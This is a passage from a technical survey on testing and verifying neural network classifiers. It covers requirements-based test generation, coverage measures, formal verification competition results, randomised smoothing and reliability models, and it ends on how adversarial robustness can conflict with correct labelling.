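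They estimate the whole system's safety from an assumed miss rate of 4% per image-processing channel, in line with published failure rates, rather than from this test. A module combines a neural network with conventional software and reports a clear track only if both do, so it misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of obstacles. Three such modules together miss about 4 in a billion. With two obstacles (or spells of degraded camera data) a day, that gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, far below the assumed limit of 10⁻⁷.

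The multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently. If one obstacle in 100,000 causes all of them to fail, the rate rises to 8 × 10⁻⁷, eight times the limit. Szegedy and colleagues and Goodfellow and colleagues found that different networks often make the same mistakes, so the channels may not be independent. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical check for independence, but it compares the pixels two channels relied on, not their failures.

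### Pictures drawn from requirements

*RBT4DNN* starts from the specification, whereas a region bounded by null curves need not match any phrase in one. Its requirements have the form "if the picture has these features, the network shall do that". One of them forbids a car to accelerate if a vehicle is in the same lane and less than 10 metres ahead. This is deliberately less strict than the Virginia traffic law it is based on, so any network that violates the requirement also violates the law. The oracle only has to check whether the acceleration is positive.

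The method labels existing training images with recognisable features, such as "in the same lane", and selects those that fit a requirement. It then adapts a text-to-image model using the selected images and generates new test images for that requirement. The study covers 23 requirements.

| Pictures | Requirements | Example | Accuracy of the tested networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 6 | a very thick 7 gets the label 7 | 99.5% |
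| faces | 6 | a person with glasses and wavy hair gets the label "eyeglasses" | 90.3% |
| simulated driving | 7 | the car slows down for a red or yellow light | does not apply |
| ImageNet | 4 | an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs gets the name of some bird | 85.4% to 87.1% |

The researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each requirement and repeated this ten times. In the first three collections, networks failed on some pictures for 17 of the 19 requirements. On ImageNet, three networks passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests for each requirement. These rates exceed the networks' ordinary accuracy because any bird's name counts as correct for a bird.

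A test may fail because its picture doesn't show what the requirement describes. *RBT4DNN* reports false positive rates below 11.5%, but it calculates them as shares of all tests rather than of failures. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is close ahead, the rate was 11.3%, yet all 30 failures that people inspected were false positives. Each picture had a vehicle close ahead, so the network was right not to accelerate. When the researchers removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the data used to adapt the picture generator, only one of 1,000 new tests failed, and its picture didn't fit the requirement either.

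Other failures show that a single requirement can cover very different situations. The driving network often failed to slow down at red lights, and in the failing pictures the researchers inspected, the light was far down the road. They suggest adding "within 25 meters" to the requirement, which is a split in Cheng and Yan's sense. Among faces with glasses, comparing passing and failing pictures suggested that gender affected the result. On ImageNet, all three networks often labelled an insect sitting on a large flower as the flower.

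### Changing what should not matter

Generating new pictures for a requirement measures how often a network fails, but it doesn't show how far a particular pass extends. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, test this directly. They start from 100 pictures on which a network meets a requirement and use an image-editing model to change a feature that the requirement doesn't mention. Ten edited versions of each picture make 1,000 tests per feature. If Δ(x, f) is the picture x with feature f changed, they check whether

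x passes ⇒ Δ(x, f) passes

for every starting picture and every irrelevant feature. This is the uniformity hypothesis again, for a subdomain that a person can describe in words.

| Requirement | Feature changed | Tests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| do not accelerate towards a close vehicle | background | 0% |
| | vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
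| | vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| do not steer left from the leftmost lane | whole background | 90.3% |
| | lighting | 29.1% |
| | traffic light pole | 26.7% |
| | lighting and traffic light pole | 51.3% |
| detect big rocks on Mars | dust storm | 2.4% |
| | strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

For this network at least, passing a test with a grey car is therefore weak evidence that it will pass with a green one. Teal also caused failures, although it wasn't on the testers' list of colours. An image-analysis model found it by comparing the failing pictures with their originals. Being able to find unlisted features is an advantage over a fixed partition, which can only separate inputs by features that somebody thought of.

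Image editing can leave traces, and a network might react to those instead of the colour. The first row of the table is evidence against this as a general explanation, because editing the whole background caused no failures for the same requirement and network. The edits also mostly preserved the features named in the requirement. Automatic checks found these features in 93.4% of the pictures on average, and Mozumder and colleagues judged from samples that the checks were too strict in the worst case.

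On average, 16.3% of the tests in the study failed. This overstates how often irrelevant changes matter, because Mozumder and colleagues had excluded several combinations of requirement and feature in which no test failed. The figures are also averages over the starting pictures, so they don't give the failure rate for any single picture.

The results also help engineers decide whether to repair the network or split a class of inputs. Separating green cars from grey ones can help them find the cause of the failure, but the network still needs repair because the requirement treats both alike.

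### Coverage measures

Testers can also partition pictures without written requirements. Some generative models have an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns the list back into a picture. Training makes the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl used such a model in 2021 for "manifold combination coverage". The manifold is the small part of the input space where realistic pictures lie, and the list of numbers gives a position on it. The tester divides the range of each number into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the tests have reached. Ten numbers with three intervals each give 59,049 combinations, but only 405 if the tester combines just two numbers at a time.

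These subdomains suit photographs better than pixel distance because they exclude the random static that makes up most of the input space. However, an adversarial change may be so slight that the encoder gives nearly the same numbers for a photograph and its adversarial copy. The two can then share a subdomain, and full coverage would not reveal the failure. *RBT4DNN* adds that test generators of this kind cannot target a particular requirement.

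Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that at least one test has activated above a chosen level. Its inventors modelled it on code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run. A test can't reveal a fault in a statement it never runs. But a network's behaviour usually depends on many units together, and the inputs that activate one unit may include pictures with every label. A small, varied set of pictures can activate nearly all the units and still leave most combinations of units untried.

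Cheng and Yan cite research that questions how useful such measures are. In one of these papers, Li and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples occur throughout the small regions that the measures define, and that testers had probably found faults because they searched for adversarial inputs, not because coverage was high. Gleirscher and colleagues, however, recommend a search guided by a more elaborate coverage measure as highly effective for finding adversarial examples. The two views are compatible because coverage can guide a search to failures even if high coverage is poor evidence that few remain.

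Activation patterns can also serve as specifications. A tester notes which units are on, and which are off, for nearly all training pictures of a seven, and ignores the other units. A verification program then tries to prove that the network labels every input with this partial pattern a seven. A proof would show that the label is constant over a region that may be much larger than a useful perturbation ball. The label could still be wrong within that region, because a picture of a one might match the pattern, and the proof would not cover an unusual seven that didn't match it.

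### What each method assumes

| Method | Inputs share a subdomain if | What a tester has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| believed equivalence | they lie in the same interval for every input | untested inputs behave like the tested ones |
| regions of constant label | a null curve connects them | every picture in a region deserves its label, and no important kind of obstacle lies outside all regions |
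| pictures drawn from requirements | they fit the same requirement | the generated pictures resemble those in use |
| changing irrelevant features | they differ only in features the requirement ignores | features that nobody varied do not matter |
| manifold combination coverage | the encoder gives them similar numbers | the network treats similar numbers alike |
| neuron coverage | they activate the same unit | failures depend on single units |

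Generating pictures from requirements needs the weakest assumption about the network, because it only estimates a failure rate and doesn't infer from one passing test that the whole subdomain would pass. However, it takes thousands of tests per requirement.

If each requirement allowed only one label, dividing its pictures further by the network's regions of constant label would make every subdomain homogeneous, as in Hamlet and Taylor's perfect partition. But it would have the same drawback as their partition, because testing the network on a grey car can't reveal the subdomain that contains the green cars.

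## Can robustness be established region by region, so that single tests count again?

A tester who can't find a network's hidden subdomains can instead pick an input, choose a region around it, and look for evidence that the network's label stays the same throughout. If the evidence is a proof, and the specification requires one label in that region, a single passing test covers the whole region. The margin radius gives the simplest such proof, but for large networks, the Lipschitz constants that are easy to compute make the radius too small to be useful. Programs called verifiers do better by calculating bounds for one region at a time.

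### Passing bounds through the layers

Consider a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and the score for A exceeds the score for B by

g = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The network outputs A wherever g is positive. To prove that it outputs A for every input, a verifier can pass intervals through the network. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Therefore g is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is too low to prove that g is always positive, although g never falls below 0.5. The bound is too low because the interval calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which no input can make them do.

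Linear bounds avoid this mistake by keeping track of where each number came from. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, this gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

The z cancels, so g is at least 0.5 and the label is A everywhere.

In a deeper network, the straight-line bound is usually too loose at many units, and the errors add up. The verifier can then split the region according to whether one unit is on or off, and calculate new bounds for each part. In the example, if x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is 0 and even the interval calculation gives g ≥ 0.5. The other case is symmetric. Branch and bound repeats such splits until every part has a positive lower bound or the verifier finds an input with the wrong label. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that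 the best tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors.

### Why exact checking is hard

If the bounds leave k units undecided, branch and bound may have to examine up to 2ᵏ cases. Better engineering can reduce this number in practice, but some verification problems will probably stay hard, because an exact verifier could also solve 3-SAT, a famously hard problem in logic. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c".

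To turn the problem into a network, give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). For the clause above, add a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b). With true-or-false inputs, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise, so the sum over all clauses counts the violations. Inputs between 0 and 1 have to be excluded too. For each variable x, two more units can compute

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

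which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes both the number of violations and the sum of these penalties zero. Nobody knows a method that solves every 3-SAT problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and the same is therefore true of exact verification. This is what it means to call verification NP-hard.

The result concerns the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, and at least two verifiers solved them all. A network that behaves simply can also be hard to verify. Another benchmark rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function but leave more units undecided. A verifier timeout is therefore not evidence that the network's label changes.

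### What verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with seven ranked tools and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Both included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, while the smallest network in 2026 had about 100. But including a large network in a contest doesn't mean that anyone can prove much about it.

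The tool α,β-CROWN won in both years. In the main part of the 2026 contest, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the questions came from a single benchmark with very small networks, so the results for separate benchmarks are more informative than the total.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
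| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The number of parameters doesn't predict difficulty well, since the tool settled every question about the databases and video streaming. The CIFAR-100 result is better than it looks, because the benchmark's designers had removed the images that a simple method could verify.

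The collision-avoidance networks show the most progress. They advise aircraft when to turn, and their ten properties come from requirements on their behaviour, not from small balls around recorded inputs. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question. For a network this small, a proof can cover a whole subdomain of the specification, so nobody has to extrapolate from a test.

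Image classifiers are harder to verify. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and a verifier proves robust. The next table gives certified accuracy for networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art in certified training, which aims to make networks provably robust. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Network | Data and limit | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passing tests proved to cover their ball |
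|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 79% |
| wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 71% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 62% |
| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 67% |

The last column, calculated from the two before it, is encouraging because, for most passing tests, the verifier proved what testers would otherwise have to assume under the uniformity hypothesis. But making such proofs possible reduces the networks' accuracy. The network in the third row labels only 57.2% of images correctly without an attack, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench labels 75.3% correctly even under attack at the same limit.

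Unfinished proofs also make networks difficult to compare. At 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wide network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The true share of images classified robustly is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide network and between 66.0% and 72.6% for the narrower one, so either could be more robust.

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result (or missing counterexample) for the winning verifier and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. They would eventually like every claim of robustness to come with a proof that another program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic while the real network rounds its results. A counterexample very close to the border between two labels may disappear when different software runs the same network.

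### Regions that follow meaning

The image results in the last table concern pixel balls, which exclude most of the variation that a specification covers. Verifiers can also handle other regions that can be described with a few numbers. One competition benchmark joins a digit classifier to a second network that produces slanted versions of a digit, and the verifier checks a range of the numbers that control the slant. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and refuted the other eight. A proof covers every image the second network can produce in that range, but people may write slanted digits that it would never produce.

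Such regions can also be extremely small. The moving-camera benchmark uses ranges such as 0.00001 metres of movement or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, far less than any real camera moves between two pictures.

The sentence benchmark uses a language model to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Its designers generated variants of a sentence that keep its meaning and drew the smallest box containing their embeddings. The verifier then checked whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label. One data set concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human, and another concerns medical questions. The property held for 418 of 1,080 boxes, or 39%. This figure probably underestimates how uniformly the classifier treats real sentences, because a counterexample may be a point in the box that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

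Establishing robustness region by region is still largely infeasible for full language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a check of the next token predicted by GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. At a radius of 0.002, the check passed for 54% of 50 samples. The method depends on a safety factor chosen by experiment. With a factor of 1.5, it sometimes certified regions that contained failures. A factor of 2 removed these errors but lowered the pass rate to 40%. The result is therefore good evidence of stability but not a proof. A region this small is also unlikely to contain any other prompt, so certifying it does little to help a tester cover different wordings.

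### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to get a robustness guarantee for a network of any size without examining its internals. Their method, randomised smoothing, replaces a network f with a new classifier. To classify an input x, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and outputs the most common label.

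Suppose the winning label has probability p, which is more than one half. If somebody moves the input by a Euclidean distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some copies may now get a different label. The loss is greatest when a flat border separates the winning label from the others and the movement is straight towards it. Even then, the winning label keeps a probability of at least

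Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

s · Φ⁻¹(p)

which is the certified radius. Ford and colleagues used the same formula as an estimate for ordinary networks. For the vote it is a guarantee, because a flat border is the worst case.

If s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. But the tester has to estimate p from a sample. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.987, which reduces the radius to 1.11. The number of copies needed grows quickly with the radius, as the next table shows for the best case, in which every copy gets the same label.

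| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower limit for p (99.9% confidence) | Radius for s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

With a hundred times as many runs, the radius grows by little more than half. The confidence level also applies to each certificate separately, so among 1,000 certified inputs, one may well have a radius that is too large.

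The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, so the finished product has to use the vote as well, which means running the network many times for every prediction. The network also has to recognise very noisy pictures. Increasing s widens the radius for a given p, but it makes the pictures harder to recognise, so p tends to fall. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5.

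These radii are also smaller than they look. If a change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, a Euclidean distance of 1.16 lets each value change by only 1.16/388 = 0.003, less than one brightness step. Randomised smoothing therefore makes a single test count for large networks, but only in a small region.

### Safe regions from clusters

A region doesn't have to be centred on a tested input. The SAFESCAD project studied cars that share control with a human driver, and used a network that predicts whether the driver will react slowly, at medium speed or fast. *Verification of the learned model*, by Grese and Pasareanu, explains how to find larger regions for such a network.

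The method first groups similar data points into clusters that each contain only one label. It then calculates the centre of each cluster, the centroid, and uses a verifier to find how far one can move from it before the network's label changes. The ball around the centroid with this verified radius is a "safe region". Grese and Pasareanu expect these regions to be larger than balls around single inputs, because each starts from many inputs that share a label. While driving, the car could also treat a prediction with more caution if the input lies outside every safe region.

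They also describe weaker properties that may be enough for safety. Targeted robustness rules out only one specific wrong label. For example, a verifier might prove that no input near a slow driver is labelled "fast", even if some are labelled "medium". This is a uniformity hypothesis about the worst mistake alone, and it can hold in a larger region than full robustness. A verifier can also vary features one at a time, up or down, to find which ones the prediction depends on most.

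A tester would need to know what share of real inputs falls inside the safe regions, because the proofs reduce the number of random tests needed by that share. The guidance gives no figure for it. Without any proofs, 1,000 random tests without a failure limit the failure rate to about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Suppose safe regions cover 60% of the operational profile, and a test in each region has confirmed its label. The tester then needs to sample only the remaining 40%. If 400 random tests there all pass, the failure rate outside the safe regions is below about 3/400, and the overall rate is below about 0.4 × 3/400 = 0.3%, the same limit as before with 60% fewer random tests.

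### Predicting combinations of changes

When proofs are impractical, testers can sample a region instead. This doesn't guarantee robustness for every input, but it can cover changes such as blur and darkness that are awkward to specify formally for a verifier. The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Three kinds of change at six levels of severity each (including none) give 6³ = 216 combinations, and each must be tried on every test image.

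*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests only the combinations with at most two changes and predicts the rest. Of the 216 combinations, one has no change, 15 have one and 75 have two, which leaves 125 to predict. If the changes acted independently, the accuracies for single changes could be multiplied. A network that is right on 90% of enlarged pictures, 80% of pictures with altered contrast and 70% of blurred ones would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of pictures with all three changes. Since changes often interact, *TestifAI* instead trains a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the results for single changes and pairs. It also stops testing a combination once the measured accuracy has settled.

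| Task | Network runs for all 216 combinations | Runs for up to two changes | Runs with early stopping | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 600,000 | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.2 million | 900,000 | 845,000 | 62% |
| objects in driving scenes | 216,000 | 90,000 | 58,000 | 73% |
| traffic signs | 2.7 million | 1.1 million | 458,000 | 83% |
| pairs of questions | 108,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 58% |

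More than 90% of the predicted accuracies were within 10 percentage points of the true value, but this figure includes the combinations used for training, which are easy to predict. A harder check used the 27 combinations in which all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which the random forest had seen. On each of the five tasks, the predicted average accuracy for these combinations was off by at most 10.9 points.

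This precision is enough to show that a traffic-sign classifier copes badly with dark, blurred pictures, but not to support a claim that a system fails once in 10,000 inputs. TestifAI also makes its own uniformity assumption, that accuracy varies regularly as changes become more severe and combine. Arif and colleagues accept that this assumption can fail if three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and suggest running some three-way tests when that seems likely. They also say that the method does not apply to adversarial attacks, which have no natural levels of severity.

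Because the predicted accuracies are averages over pictures, TestifAI helps a tester decide where to run more tests, but it doesn't extend the result of a single test.

### Sampling several regions at once

Downing and Bultan, in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, stay closer to individual inputs. Their tool, MuL2, takes a large set of correctly labelled pictures and samples only the surface of the Euclidean ball around each one, since pictures further from the original are more likely to fail. Restricting sampling to the surface makes little difference in high dimensions, because about 86% of the volume of a ball of radius 4 in 784 dimensions lies within 0.01 of its surface. In their experiments, sampling the surface found only slightly more failures than sampling the whole ball.

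Izza and Marques-Silva object to robustness because every classifier must change its label somewhere. Treating the balls together helps answer this objection. If balls around two pictures with different labels overlap, MuL2 treats the overlap as uncertain and does not count failures there. With large balls around 1,000 digits, this removed 279 of 15,573 apparent failures for one network and 342 of 12,098 for another. These are small shares, but a tool that checked each ball separately would have reported the removed failures as faults.

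In two hours of testing with smaller balls, MuL2 found 10,798 failures in LeNet-1, an early digit classifier, and 554 in its successor LeNet-5, around the same 1,000 digits. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, it found 1,310 failures around 2,000 pictures, involving 132 different pairs of correct and wrong labels. A network for Chinese street signs was 98% accurate, but MuL2 found 390 altered pictures of an exclamation-mark warning sign that the network labelled as a pedestrian crossing. Knowing which labels a network confuses can help engineers decide what to repair.

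Downing and Bultan give each tool or setting a fixed amount of time and count the failures it finds, without reporting the number of network runs. So the counts don't show what share of each ball fails, which a tester would need to know to judge how much evidence a passing test provides. A faster network also allows more samples in the same time, so it may produce more failures.

### Adding up small cells

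A reliability model can turn such shares into a failure rate for the whole system. Dong, Zhao and colleagues developed one in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the failing share of each cell, and weight it by the probability that an input in use falls into that cell. If cell i has weight wᵢ and failing share λᵢ, the probability of failure per input is

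w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + w_kλ_k

Here is an example with three cells.

| Cell | Weight in the operational profile | Failing share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 |
| second | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| third | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| all | 1 | | 0.00227 |

The system fails on about one input in 440. The third cell accounts for 88% of the failures but only a tenth of the inputs.

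The uniformity hypothesis would require every failing share to be 0 or 1. This model allows any value from 0 to 1, so it still works for networks that are not robust. It does need the specification to be uniform within each cell, so that every input there should get the same label. One labelled picture then provides the oracle for the whole cell, and the tester can try thousands of variations without paying anyone to label them. Estimating a failing share by drawing inputs evenly from a cell also assumes that users' inputs are spread evenly within it.

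Dividing the inputs into cells has two further advantages over plain random testing. The tester can update the result when the operational profile changes. If the weights become 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the failure rate rises to 0.00625, and no new tests are necessary as long as the failing shares still hold. The tester can also concentrate on the cells that matter. For the most precise estimate, the number of tests in each cell should be proportional to

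wᵢ · √(λᵢ(1 − λᵢ))

In the example, about half of all tests should go to the third cell. The estimate is then as precise as one from three times as many purely random tests. To achieve this, the tester has to know roughly where the failures are, much as in Hamlet and Taylor's "suspicion testing".

Dong, Zhao and colleagues tried their model on artificial data, on standard benchmarks, and in case studies with simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. An earlier paper on the model, led by Zhao, calls its case studies simplified and lists the lack of correctly labelled data and the number of cells as basic difficulties.

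The second difficulty is severe for pictures. In the CIFAR-10 measurements by Yang and colleagues, training pictures with different labels differed by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, so cells with sides of 0.2 would keep these pictures apart. But dividing each of the 3,072 values into five intervals produces 5^3072 cells, or about 10^2147. A tester can sample cells instead of listing them, but this brings back the limits of random testing. Another option is to divide up the shorter list of numbers that an encoder produces for each picture, but then the tester has to trust that the encoder keeps apart the pictures that the network treats differently.

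The weights are also uncertain, because someone has to estimate the operational profile from recorded inputs, and rare conditions will have few records. If the third cell's true weight is 0.2 instead of 0.1, its contribution doubles, however carefully the tester measured its failing share.

### What standards and guidance ask for

International standards treat robustness as a property to assess in its own right. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (2021), an overview of robustness assessment for neural networks, groups the methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods. One property it covers is stability, or whether the output stays the same over a stated range of inputs. Stability is close to local robustness, but the user still has to choose the range and decide how much stability is enough.

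ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) gives non-binding guidance on testing AI systems, including combinatorial and metamorphic testing. In metamorphic testing, the tester checks a relation between outputs, for example that a slightly rotated picture gets the same label as the original. This lets the tester check part of the uniformity hypothesis instead of assuming it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more demanding. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, passing requirements-based tests is not enough on its own. EASA also asks developers to verify that the trained model is stable under small changes and robust in adverse conditions. They have to address both the tests and these checks again for the version that runs on the aircraft, since converting a model for other hardware can change its results.

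An aviation benchmark in the verification competitions illustrates what such evidence could look like. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that predict how long a mechanical component will last. Some properties limit how far the prediction may move when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to rise or fall consistently as an input changes, or to stay in a given range when the inputs stay in theirs. Ladner and colleagues report that seven verifiers settled all 62 questions in 2026, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The largest of these networks has 262,000 parameters.

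## Does robustness make a passing test trustworthy?

A classifier that labels every picture "cat" has perfect local robustness, because no change to a picture can change its label. On a test set with ten categories in equal numbers, it is wrong on 90% of the pictures. The tester therefore still has to check that a picture's label is correct, however large the region around the picture in which the label stays the same.

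For a network that is usually wrong, more robustness can even do harm. Suppose there are only two labels, the network is right on a share A of the original inputs, and a change to an input leaves the network's label alone with probability R. If these are independent and the required label stays the same, the network is right on a changed input with probability

A · R + (1 − A)(1 − R)

because it was either right and kept its label or wrong and switched. With A = 0.4, this is 0.42 at R = 0.9 but only 0.40 at R = 1. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives the general rule that below an accuracy of one half, increasing robustness lowers accuracy on changed inputs. Few testers will meet a network that bad. A more practical danger is an accurate network that keeps its label when the required label changes.

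### Different pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier that can also run backwards. Its last layer produces the category scores and many other numbers that are not used for classification. They combined the scores of one picture with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. They could give a picture almost any content this way without changing any of its 1,000 ImageNet scores. The network's error rate was close to that of standard networks of the time, and searching for such pictures produced nearly the same effect in a standard network that cannot run backwards.

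A network that reduces about 150,000 numbers to 1,000 scores has to give many inputs the same scores, and these inputs include clear pictures of different things. Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and attribute it to the training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but gives it no reason to use the rest. However, they didn't limit how much an image could change, so their examples don't show that this happens within a small ball around an input.

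### What people see inside the ball

Later work found such pictures inside the balls that robustness research uses. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained for robustness are more vulnerable to these pictures than ordinary classifiers are. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with human labels.

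The researchers started from MNIST test digits. For each one, a program found the most similar training digit with a different label, allowing small rotations and shifts, then changed the test digit to look as much like it as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. For the unaltered digits, everyone agreed on 98 out of 100.

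| Largest change per pixel | Who altered the digits | Digits that got a new label from people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | person | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | person | 88% |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested these digits on a network proven to label at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes within the limit never change the correct label, and for many of these digits they did.

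On digits that people relabeled after changes within 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, while a network designed for robustness agreed 8% of the time. These percentages come from few images, all digits. Training against larger changes also made networks agree with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training helped, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than an ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that no method at the time improved resistance to changes that alter the label people give while keeping robustness to ordinary adversarial changes.

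The problem also affects photographs at the standard limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues checked which of the 2,629 altered pictures that fooled their CIFAR-10 network were still valid. They counted a picture as valid if two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had made the picture look like something else. Leaving out the invalid pictures raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

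### Choosing a radius

Each input has a smallest change that alters its required label. A radius above that size would require wrong answers, and one well below it would leave many harmless changes unchecked. The distance between labelled examples is a poor guide to the right radius. People gave a new label to about a fifth of the MNIST digits that the program altered within a radius of 0.3, even though any radius below 0.369, half the smallest distance between training digits with different labels, would seem safe. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so it lacks the ambiguous shapes in between.

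A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. If inputs with the same required label were always closer together than inputs with different labels, a classifier could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

Some definitions of robustness let the radius vary between inputs. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) requires a classifier to keep its label only within the largest ball where the best possible predictor also keeps its label. This definition suits testing, but nobody has the best possible predictor, so the paper also proposes a substitute that uses only data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) distinguishes "constant-in-the-ball" robustness, where the label must not change, from "exact-in-the-ball"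 robustness, where the label must be correct everywhere in the ball. Common verifiers and attacks check for the first property, although testers want the second.

### A border at 0.5

A one-dimensional example shows how correctness and robustness conflict. Let the input be a number between 0 and 1, and let the specification require label A below 0.5 and label B from 0.5 upwards. Let the robustness radius be 0.1. To be correct and robust at 0.45, a classifier must output A everywhere from 0.35 to 0.55, but A is wrong from 0.5 upwards. A classifier therefore cannot be both correct and robust at every input between 0.4 and 0.6. If inputs are spread evenly, even a perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of only 80%.

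When inputs are spread unevenly, a worse classifier can get a higher score. Suppose 30% of the inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.5, 5% between 0.5 and 0.6, and another 5% between 0.6 and 0.7.

| Classifier switches from A to B at | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 90% |

Moving the switch to 0.6 makes the many inputs just below 0.5 robust, but only because the classifier now gives the wrong label between 0.5 and 0.6. The certified digit network made the same kind of mistake.

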